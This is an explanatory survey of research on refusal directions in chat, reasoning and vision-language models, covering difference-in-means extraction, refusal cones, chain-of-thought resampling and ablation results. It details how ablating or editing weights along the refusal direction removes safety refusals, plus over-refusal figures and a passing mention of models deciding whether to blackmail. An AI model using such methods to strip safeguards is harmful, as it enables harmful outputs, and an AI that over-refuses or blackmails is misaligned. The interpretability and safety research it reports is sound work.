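# Refusal directions in reasoning models and vision-language models

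## The single refusal direction in text chat models, and how it is tested

A refusal direction is a vector in a language model's activations that distinguishes requests the model refuses from those it answers. Developers train chat models to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one such vector largely controls this behaviour in 13 open-source chat models. Erasing it from the activations made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

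All 13 models accepted only text and began answering immediately. Among newer systems, reasoning models write a long chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, vision-language models (VLMs) accept images as well as text, and some do both. Judging whether a single direction still controls refusal in these systems depends partly on what the original experiments established, and later work on text models has already narrowed those findings.

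### Extracting the direction

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries one vector for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer adds to this vector in two steps. An attention step adds information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward network computes on the updated vector and adds the result. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

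Chat models also wrap each user message in a fixed template. The template tokens that follow the message mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. These end-of-prompt tokens are the last thing the model processes before it writes, and because attention lets them draw on the whole request, Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal there. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and token, and subtracted:

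r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

This method, called difference-in-means, yields one candidate vector for each combination of layer and end-of-prompt token, or 160 in Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers and five such tokens. The researchers tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the vector whose removal weakened refusal most, among those that made the model refuse harmless instructions when added and hardly changed its output on them when removed. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might encode little more than the opening word of a refusal.

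Two interventions use the result. Write r̂ for r scaled to length 1. Directional ablation removes an activation's component along r̂:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Activation addition moves the activation along r by a chosen multiple α:

x′ = x + αr

Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction r at every layer and token. They added r only at the layer it came from, at every token, with α fixed at 1.

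This example uses a residual stream with only two numbers per token. If activations average (4, 3) on harmful requests and (1, −1) on harmless ones, their difference is r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of the activation (2, 1) onto r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Ablation subtracts 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. Adding r to the original activation with α = 1 gives (5, 5), whose projection is 7.0.

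Subtracting r also suppresses refusal, but researchers usually ablate it instead because ablation changes harmless activations less. In the same example, the harmful average has a projection of 4.8 and the harmless average has one of −0.2. Ablation sets both to zero, so harmless activations barely move. Subtracting r would bring the harmful average down to −0.2 but push the harmless average to −5.2, far from anything the model normally produces. Subtraction is also more disruptive in real models. On Llama-3 8B's own ordinary answers, Arditi and colleagues measured a prediction loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) of 0.195 with no intervention, 0.213 under ablation and 0.441 under subtraction.

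### Necessity and sufficiency

A single direction mediates refusal if removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests (necessity) and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones (sufficiency). Arditi and colleagues tested both conditions on models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

The test of whether the direction is necessary for refusal used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories of harm. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, and ablating the direction reduced refusal across the set. In Llama-3 8B, the share of responses containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. The test of sufficiency used 100 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. The models normally refuse almost none of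 these, but they began to refuse them when the direction was added. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

The evidence that adding the direction is enough to cause refusal is stronger for some models than for others. During selection, the researchers estimated refusal from the probability that the response's first token is one that opens a refusal ("I" for Llama-3). They converted this probability to log-odds, where zero means an even chance. Adding the chosen vector on harmless validation prompts gave average log-odds of 7.681 in Llama-3 8B, but only 0.126 in Llama-3 70B, barely better than even.

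Ablation had little other effect on the chat models. Accuracy on general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning dropped by less than 1% on average, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Scores on TruthfulQA fell more consistently, by 1.0 to 5.9 points in every model. Its questions touch on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, so a model that refuses less could plausibly answer them differently without having lost any ability.

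With the direction removed, Llama-2 models still refused most harmful requests when given their default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), which asks for safe and ethical answers. Something other than the direction can therefore sustain refusal in these models. Arditi and colleagues made the ablation permanent through a mathematically equivalent edit to the weights, then tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a second benchmark. Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt and 22.6% with the default one. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen 7B's own minimal system prompt had little effect, and the model still complied with 75.5% of the requests when given the Llama-2 prompt.

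Arditi and colleagues presented their work as an existence proof and did not settle what the vector represents, which might be refusal, "harm" or "danger". Their method could not distinguish these because a chat model refuses almost every harmful request in such a data set and answers almost every harmless one, so the subtraction captures whatever differs between the two groups. They also found that in base models, which have had no chat or safety training, activations on harmful prompts align with the chat model's refusal direction and those on harmless prompts do not. Since base models do not refuse by default, the vector probably began as a representation of something else, which safety training later linked to refusal.

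### Cones of refusal directions

Difference-in-means always returns one vector per layer and token, so it cannot rule out other refusal directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent. Starting from a random vector, they adjusted it until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it left the output on harmless requests unchanged.

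They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. An N-dimensional cone consists of all combinations λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ of perpendicular basis vectors in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In the two-dimensional example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a cone that fills the upper right quadrant, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) is one of infinitely many vectors in it. A cone counts as a refusal cone only if every vector in it passes both tests. The researchers drew 256 vectors from each cone, ablated them one at a time and scored the answers to JailbreakBench requests. They report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried. As dimensions were added, the weakest vectors in a cone became less effective, and this happened sooner in small models than in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Model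 size may matter because larger models have a wider residual stream, with 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

Several perpendicular directions could still affect refusal through the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found a vector perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, but ablating either one weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore set a stricter condition called representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions that met this condition still raised compliance well above what random vectors did, though each new direction raised it less than the last. In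 Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

The search itself is biased, because the example answers and refusals that guided it came from models under intervention with the difference-in-means direction. Every new vector was therefore optimised to reproduce that direction's effects. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that these shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They did check whether inputs can affect the extra directions, and found that changing only the prompt text could suppress one of the independent directions. A single vector can still pass both of the original tests, but it is not the only one that can, so finding one working direction in a new type of model does not show that refusal there has only one.

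### Harmfulness apart from refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last end-of-prompt token, both of which can draw on the entire request. Deleting the end-of-prompt tokens reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. This suggests that the refusal signal forms largely on those template tokens.

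To learn what the model encodes at each position, they examined its mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. They averaged the activations of correctly handled requests into two reference points, one for refused harmful requests and one for answered harmless ones, and used cosine similarity to check which point the mistakes were closer to. At the last instruction token, harmful requests were close to the harmful reference point even when the model answered them. At the last end-of-prompt token, the grouping followed the model's behaviour, so harmless requests it refused were grouped with the refused harmful ones. In Llama-2, this second pattern appeared only in the later layers.

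Subtracting mean activations at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction, and adding it to harmless requests also makes models refuse. The sufficiency test alone therefore cannot identify a refusal direction, because a model that is made to represent a request as harmful will then refuse it. Zhao and colleagues separated the two directions with their reply inversion task. They took a harmless instruction, such as one about how to "kill the lights" in a room, and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The correct reply is "No", which is also a way to refuse. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to a yes, while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". The first result is the stronger evidence. A model with no intervention would also reply "No", so the second result rules out a change of judgement but shows little about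 what the refusal direction does.

Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its harmfulness representation. A model can therefore comply with a request that it internally represents as harmful, so researchers cannot tell from its answer alone whether it failed to recognize the harm or failed to refuse.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, requests that treat the model as human, requests beyond its abilities, and requests too incomplete to answer. They used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B and averaged over 32 prompts per group.

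The directions differ substantially. In Gemma, most pairs had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity between the directions for hate speech and crime reached 0.917. The direction for incomplete requests was close to perpendicular to the one for wrongly refused harmless requests, with a similarity of −0.062. Safety and content-policy refusals formed one cluster, and refusals over missing abilities or missing information formed another.

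Adding any of the directions had much the same effect. The researchers used 200 prompts on which the unmodified model refused exactly half of the harmful and half of the harmless requests. At the strongest setting in Gemma, all 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92% for both kinds of request. The manner of refusing varied, with some directions producing moral objections, others reminders that the model is not human, and others short expressions of confusion. Much of the uniformity in refusal rates is a ceiling effect, since rates near 100% leave little room for differences. At a moderate strength, refusal of harmless requests ranged from 38% for three of the non-safety directions to 82% for professional advice. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests was an exception and left both refusal rates at their starting level of about one half.

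Ablation showed much clearer differences between the directions. The table gives the percentage of previously refused requests, pooled over all 11 categories, that each model stopped refusing after Joad and colleagues removed a direction.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Help with crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Wrongly refused harmless requests | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
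| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

A direction built from prompts of all 11 categories did work broadly, which Joad and colleagues take as evidence of a shared core of refusal. They found the same structure with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of more interpretable features. Some features were common to all categories, and a long tail of others was specific to a few. The general safety direction flipped only 14.1% of refusals in Llama-3-8B, whereas Arditi and colleagues had reduced refusals in the same model from 95% to 1%. The two experiments used different training prompts, test requests, and methods for choosing the vector and scoring refusals, so the gap has no single explanation. It does show that whether a direction is necessary for refusal depends on the particular vector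 and the distribution of requests, and that a direction extracted from one sort of prompt can fail on another.

### Scoring a refusal

Every percentage above depends on a rule for deciding what counts as a refusal. The oldest rule, which also takes the least compute, is phrase matching. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of 12 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". Because this rule ignores the rest of the text, they also used Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to label responses as safe or unsafe.

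Phrase matching and the classifier often disagree. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama-3 70B explained that the Earth is round, a response with no refusal phrase and no harmful content. An ablated Qwen 72B opened with a refusal but then supplied the harmful content, so phrase matching scored the response as a refusal and the classifier scored it as unsafe. For the ablated Llama-3 8B, phrase matching implies 99% compliance, but the classifier labeled only 85% of responses unsafe.

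Wollschläger and colleagues scored their ablation experiments with a StrongREJECT judge, a model that grades each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing compliance. This grade separates real help from vague or empty answers, but an intervention that damages a model and makes it ramble lowers the score just as a refusal would. For refusals induced on harmless requests, they used phrase matching instead. Joad and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier that labels each response as refusal or compliance and so can catch refusals phrased in unusual ways.

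These choices matter more once a model reasons before it answers. A model may write "I cannot help with this" halfway through its chain of thought and then comply fully, but a search for refusal phrases anywhere in the text would record a refusal. Arditi et al. and Wollschläger et al. both limit responses to 512 tokens, which could cut off many reasoning models before they reach an answer.

### Reasoning models

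Like other language models, a reasoning model generates its output as one continuous sequence, token by token. It first writes a chain of thought that can run to thousands of tokens, then a marker that closes it, and then the answer. Developers train models to do this through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, or through distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one's outputs.

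The extraction method takes the difference in means at the last end-of-prompt token because, in a chat model, the answer starts right after it. In a reasoning model, the chain of thought starts there instead. The decision to refuse may not have formed yet, so the difference in means could capture harmfulness, or a plan to think about policy, instead of refusal. The first-token shortcut for choosing among candidate vectors also fails, because the first token is now part of the reasoning.

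The chain of thought further complicates the two tests, because each token the model writes becomes input for later tokens. An intervention applied at all tokens changes the activations during reasoning and therefore the text of the reasoning, which then influences the answer. If refusal disappears under ablation, the cause may be the missing direction when the model answers or reasoning text that led to compliance. Conversely, a written conclusion that the request is unacceptable could sustain a refusal after the direction is removed, much as the system prompt seems to have done in Llama-2. Ablation also reduces some capabilities in reasoning models, whereas it has almost no side effects in chat models.

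### Vision-language models

A vision-language model usually joins three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and computes a vector for each. A projector, typically a small network, converts these vectors to the width of the language model's residual stream. The language model then processes these image tokens in the same sequence as the text tokens and writes a reply. Developers often start from a language model that already refuses harmful text, then train the combined system on pairs of images and text, with far less attention to harmful images.

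This design does not guarantee that a harmful picture produces activations like those of the same request in words. Adding an image shifts the activations, which is called the modality shift, and this could interfere with refusal. In the two-dimensional example, an image might move a typical harmful request from (4, 3) to (2, 1). Its projection along r̂ would fall from 4.8 to 2.0, below the midpoint of 2.3 between the harmful and harmless averages, although the request is as harmful as before. The projection onto a direction taken from text may therefore be too small for harmful image inputs, even if refusal still depends on that direction.

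A new direction extracted from images can again mix refusal with other features. If only the harmful examples contain pictures, the subtraction captures the presence of a picture as well as the harm. Using matched pictures in both sets removes that confound, but the direction may still reflect what the pictures show, such as weapons or blood, more than refusal.

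## Resampling the reasoning of four models to find where refusal is decided

A reasoning model could decide whether to refuse when it finishes processing the prompt, during its chain of thought, or only when it begins the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for that point in four open-source models by sampling many responses to each request. A language model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different chains of thought. Researchers can then keep all or part of a chain fixed and sample new continuations from it.

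### Four models and their training

Three of the four models learned to reason through distillation. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 samples from its 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1. The smaller models had no reinforcement learning. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 went through a reinforcement learning stage with a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, but they found no documented safety training for the two distilled models.

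Qwen3-8B also learned from a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. It was trained first on this teacher's outputs, and then on its own outputs, adjusted towards the teacher's predictions. It did not go through the several stages of reinforcement learning that the teacher did.

GPT-OSS-20B is the only one of the four models that was itself trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI also explicitly trained it for safety with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety policies in its chain of thought. The model first learns from examples to recall and apply the policies, and is then trained with reinforcement learning, with rewards based on a judge model's ratings.

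### Outcomes with and without a fixed chain of thought

Yamaguchi and colleagues assembled 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks. For this experiment they added 500 borderline prompts, because GPT-OSS-20B refused so much of the original set that its outcomes hardly varied. For each of these 2,446 prompts, every model wrote five independent chains of thought, then five independent answers from each chain, for up to 25 answers. They excluded chains that ran past the token limit.

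A StrongREJECT judge scored each final answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance) without seeing the reasoning.

The test compares two standard deviations for each prompt. The first covers all 25 scores and measures how much the outcome varies when only the prompt stays the same. The second is the average of the standard deviations within each set of five answers that share a chain of thought.

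Suppose a prompt has two chains of thought, and every answer after chain A scores 0 while every answer after chain B scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each set, because the score depends entirely on which chain the model wrote. A large drop like this is evidence that the model decides during the chain of thought. If half the answers after each chain scored 0 and half scored 1, both standard deviations would be 0.5, and it would make no difference which chain the model had written. If both chains always ended in refusal, both standard deviations would be 0. There would again be no drop, but the model may still have reached each refusal by reasoning about the request, so a small drop does not show that it had decided beforehand.

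| Model | Mean score | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the CoT | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Part of these drops could be a statistical artefact, because a set of five answers is more likely than a set of 25 to miss a rare outcome and so show no spread. If a model complied with a request 10% of the time whatever its reasoning, 59% of five-answer sets would contain no compliance, compared with 7% of 25-answer sets. The average spread would fall by about a third even though the chain of thought had no influence. Qwen3-8B's drop is not much larger than that, so its average is weak evidence of any influence. For yes-or-no scores, the artefact can reduce the average spread by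 at most about 60%, however rare the outcome, so it cannot explain the 93% drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

Individual prompts provide stronger evidence than the averages. In both the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B, at least 32 prompts had chains of thought that led to opposite outcomes, while the answers from any one chain almost always agreed. If each answer were an independent coin toss, all five answers from a chain would agree once in 16 times, and this would happen in all five chains for about one prompt in a million. The prompt and the activations it produces are the same in every run, so only the sampled text of the reasoning can account for the split. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports a consistent result for the same Llama model, where steering reversed refusal in only 39% of cases when the chain of thought stayed fixed.

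Even with the reasoning fixed, the two DeepSeek distillations keep about half of their original spread in scores. Some of this probably arises because the score is graded, so answers that comply can score differently depending on how useful they are. The rest may come from a decision at the boundary between reasoning and answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a change at that boundary using a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. In reasoning models with poor safety results, the estimate stayed high for much of the reasoning and fell abruptly at the last tokens. In better-aligned models, including Qwen3's thinking version, it fell little or not at all.

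All the scores in the table come from GPT-OSS-20B, which is also one of the four models under test. Yamaguchi and colleagues used it instead of StrongREJECT's usual grader, GPT-4o-mini, to save money. The two graders' scores differed slightly on a sample of 200 answers. If GPT-OSS-20B scored answers in its own style higher, that would mainly distort comparisons between models. It would affect the comparison of two spreads within one model less, because both spreads come from the same scores.

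### Resampling sentence by sentence

The researchers adapted a method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), originally developed on mathematics problems, to find where in the reasoning the outcome settles. Bogdan and colleagues cut a model's reasoning at each sentence, had the model complete it 100 times from there, and measured how the distribution of final answers changed. They used problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects.

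Yamaguchi and colleagues applied a simpler version to the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B. They started from the prompt alone, then added the first sentence of a chain of thought, then the first two, and so on. At each step the model wrote ten new completions of the reasoning and answer. Once the text so far determines the outcome, the ten scores stop varying. They ran this on 32 prompts per model, chosen at random from those whose scores had a spread of at least 0.43 given the prompt and at most 0.03 given the chain of thought.

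In the distilled Llama model, the variation fell sharply near the start of the reasoning, in many cases after a single sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined more gradually over the trace. Ten completions give only a rough estimate, though. A model that still had a 10% chance of complying would produce ten refusals in a row about 35% of the time, so some outcomes that look settled may not be.

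Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the contrast. A student model that imitates finished reasoning may learn to reproduce its form without learning to use it, whereas reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to good outcomes. They acknowledge that the models also differ in size, at 8 and 20 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-20B also had explicit safety training, and it is the only reinforcement-trained model in the study.

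The prompts also differ, because each model's 32 came from its own high-variance set. The examples published for the Llama model are plainly harmful, such as requests for help with identity theft or for fake news designed to cause panic. Those for GPT-OSS-20B are closer to the borderline, such as a request for a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. Any model might take longer to reach a decision on a borderline request.

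The length of the reasoning also matters because the researchers plotted each sentence by its relative position in the trace. The published samples from GPT-OSS-20B are often a few short sentences long, while those from the Llama model often run to several paragraphs. A decision in the second sentence would therefore appear much later on the graph for GPT-OSS-20B than for the Llama model.

Other evidence does suggest that how a model learns to reason affects its refusals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distillation with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In its test of moral judgement, distilled models refused 32.00% of benign prompts, while instruction-tuned models refused 0.52%. These are final refusal rates, so they do not show when in the reasoning the decision forms.

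### The opening sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues then tested the effect of the first sentence directly. They took opening sentences from the distilled Llama model's own chains of thought, made the model begin its reasoning with each one, and sampled 15 completions. Openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In some openings the model notes that a person is asking for something, while in others it treats the task as its own problem.

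The researchers list 28 openings for six prompts. The table groups the openings by wording and gives the lowest and highest average StrongREJECT score in each group. It also shows the results of starting the distilled Qwen model with the same sentences.

| How the reasoning opens | Number of openings | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that someone is making the request | 9 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.00–0.15 |
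| Takes on the task as the model's own | 14 | 0.18–0.99 | 0.51–1.00 |
| Mixes the two, or mentions only a query | 5 | 0.00–0.39 | 0.00–0.64 |

Openings that note the request almost always led to refusal, while openings that take on the task had mixed results. For the identity theft prompt, three openings of the second kind averaged 0.98, 0.87 and 0.18 in the Llama model. This pattern comes from only six example prompts, so it is unclear how often it holds.

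The first word cannot explain the difference, because all 28 openings begin with "Okay" or "Alright". *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the same two models begin most responses to harmful requests this way, even when they eventually refuse. The paper also compared the models' activations with refusal vectors taken from ordinary chat models of the same families. On harmful prompts, the activations resembled the refusal vectors until generation began, and then the refusal signal in the reasoning models dropped at the first token. The distilled Llama model also showed a drop on harmless prompts, so part of the drop may come from the shift into reasoning.

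Changing that first token nevertheless had a large effect. When Yang and colleagues made the reasoning begin with the word "Safety", the share of unsafe answers to the StrongREJECT prompts fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen model. They used a different judge, Llama Guard 3, so the sensitivity to openings does not depend on GPT-OSS-20B's grading. Better judgement does not fully explain the improvement, because a full opening sentence about safety also raised over-refusal on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 5.2% to 22.4% in the Llama model and from 13.2% to 38.0% in the Qwen model.

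Openings also seem to affect these models in ways unrelated to refusal. *Beyond the Opening* (2026), which covers mathematics problems and includes both models, associates "Okay" and "Alright" with longer reasoning and "First" and "To" with shorter reasoning. The opening sentence may therefore set the general course of the reasoning, including whether it leads to refusal.

### Transfer to a model with the same teacher

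The Qwen column in the table shows the same pattern in a model built on a different base. The distilled Qwen model complied somewhat more in most cases, but the same openings tended to produce refusal or compliance in both models. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the two models inherited this association between openings and outcomes from DeepSeek-R1.

Such strong transfer is somewhat surprising because *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found weaker effects when it inserted sentences from one model's reasoning into another's. The models were deciding whether to blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. Sentences from another model had small and unstable effects, while sentences the model itself had produced in that context had much larger ones. The DeepSeek distillations may be an exception because they learned from the same teacher's text, so each could well have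 written the other's opening. An opening sentence also has no earlier reasoning to conflict with, unlike a sentence inserted midway.

The experiment does not isolate the teacher's role. The researchers moved openings only from the Llama model to the Qwen model and did not try them on DeepSeek-R1. A model with an unrelated teacher would be a useful control, because if the openings worked there too, the cause would more likely be something general about how language models continue a text.

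### Prompts not selected for variance

Sentence resampling requires prompts whose outcome varies, and these can be uncommon. In GPT-OSS-20B, the spread in outcomes for a given prompt averaged 0.045, so at most about one prompt in ten could have reached the threshold of 0.43. The results therefore describe how the model arrives at an outcome on its least predictable prompts.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) concluded in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that reasoning contributes little. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on thousands of harmful and benign prompts, without selecting for variance, and used four safety classifiers to label the answers. A linear probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning ranked a random refusal above a random compliance 84% to 95% of the time. The token itself was a much poorer predictor.

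The researchers also cut chains of thought short and sampled eight final answers from each fragment. With only the first 20% of the reasoning, the answers already agreed in most cases. For 70% to 97% of prompts, the model's usual answer was the same with and without reasoning. The reasoning text often gives a misleading impression of deliberation. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

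These findings are compatible with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues. The probe's balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and compliances equally, was at most 88%, so a minority of outcomes remained hard to predict at the first token. For most requests, the outcome is largely settled before the model writes any reasoning, and for some of the others it depends on which chain of thought the model writes. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at earlier positions. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, close to the tokens from which Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction in chat models.

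## Removing the refusal direction from four reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues also extracted refusal directions from the activations of the four models whose reasoning they had resampled, then ablated them, as Arditi and colleagues had done with chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all four models, but the researchers concluded that ablation worked "less reliably" than in chat models and did more damage to other abilities.

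### Two directions from each model

The researchers reused the 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from the resampling study, each with up to 25 scored answers. They extracted the directions from three quarters of the prompts and kept the other 487 for testing. The two groups they compared depend on what the model did with the request, whereas Arditi and colleagues had compared harmful instructions with harmless ones.

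To compute the end-of-prompt direction, the researchers put a prompt in the refusal group if at least 80% of its answers scored below 0.2, and in the compliance group if at least 80% scored above 0.8. They discarded all other prompts. They then averaged each group's activations over the template tokens that follow the user's message, and subtracted the compliance group's mean from the refusal group's.

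The CoT direction comes from individual chains of thought. A chain entered the refusal group if all five answers sampled from it scored below 0.2, and the compliance group if all five scored above 0.8. A prompt could supply chains to both groups if its outcome varied. The average here covers every token of the reasoning.

Grouping by behaviour reduces the overlap between harm and refusal that made the 2024 directions hard to interpret, but probably does not eliminate it. Models tend to answer milder requests, so the requests in the compliance group are likely to be less harmful on average. The CoT direction may also reflect wording, because reasoning that ends in refusal tends to mention laws, ethics or policy more often.

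The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, which Yamaguchi and colleagues take as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal. This is weak evidence, because template tokens and reasoning tokens differ in many ways unrelated to refusal, and Wollschläger and colleagues had already found perpendicular directions that affected each other under ablation.

To choose a layer for each direction, the researchers tried every layer's vector on a small part of the test set. They kept the one that raised StrongREJECT scores most while leaving most outputs complete and coherent. Using test prompts for this choice slightly biases the results in the intervention's favour. The researchers then ablated the chosen vector at every layer and token, so success with the end-of-prompt direction does not show that refusal is determined at the end of the prompt. The study tests whether the directions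 are necessary for refusal but not whether they are sufficient, because the researchers did not try adding either one.

### Prompts that all four models refuse

The first test used 24 prompts from the test set that all four models consistently refused, with scores below 0.4. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score after ablation and the percentage of generations that did not finish within the token limit. Unfinished generations count as zero in the averages.

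| Model | Score, CoT direction | Score, end-of-prompt direction | Unfinished, no ablation | Unfinished, CoT direction | Unfinished, end-of-prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.888 | 0.294 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.713 | 0.819 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.604 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.519 | 0.562 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 39.9% |

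The choice of direction mattered most in the distilled Llama model, where removing the CoT direction stopped most refusals but removing the end-of-prompt direction did not. The other three models scored slightly higher with the end-of-prompt direction. With only 24 prompts, each average could easily be off by 0.1, so these smaller differences may be due to chance.

Most outputs from Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B scored near 0 or 1, which suggests that an average near 0.5 reflects a mix of high and low scores rather than half-hearted answers throughout. The standard deviations for these two models were between 0.44 and 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1.

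### The full test set

Ablation looks much more effective on the full set of 487 test prompts. Here a prompt counts as refused if its average score across all generations is below 0.4.

| Model | Refused, no ablation | Refused, end-of-prompt direction | Refused, CoT direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
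| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Removing the CoT direction from GPT-OSS-20B reduced the number of refused prompts from about 455 to 17, but brought the average score on the 24 prompts only to 0.519. Part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts, which are probably among those where refusal is hardest to remove. The 24 make up 5% of the test set, and even the distilled Qwen model, which refuses less than a third of the test set, refuses all of them.

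The scoring rule accounts for more of the gap. If a model fully answers a prompt in 12 of 25 generations and refuses in the other 13, its average score is 0.48. That is above the 0.4 threshold, so the prompt no longer counts as refused, even though the model still refuses it more than half the time. The average score on the 24 prompts reflects this partial success, but a count based on the threshold does not. The larger set is better for judging how many prompts ablation affects, and the smaller set is better for judging how completely it removes refusal on prompts the model firmly refuses.

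### Unfinished generations in GPT-OSS-20B

When the researchers ablated the end-of-prompt direction, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 39.9% of its generations on the 24 prompts. Some chains of thought looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. These failures score zero, as refusals do, but the model refused only 7.0% of the larger set under the same intervention.

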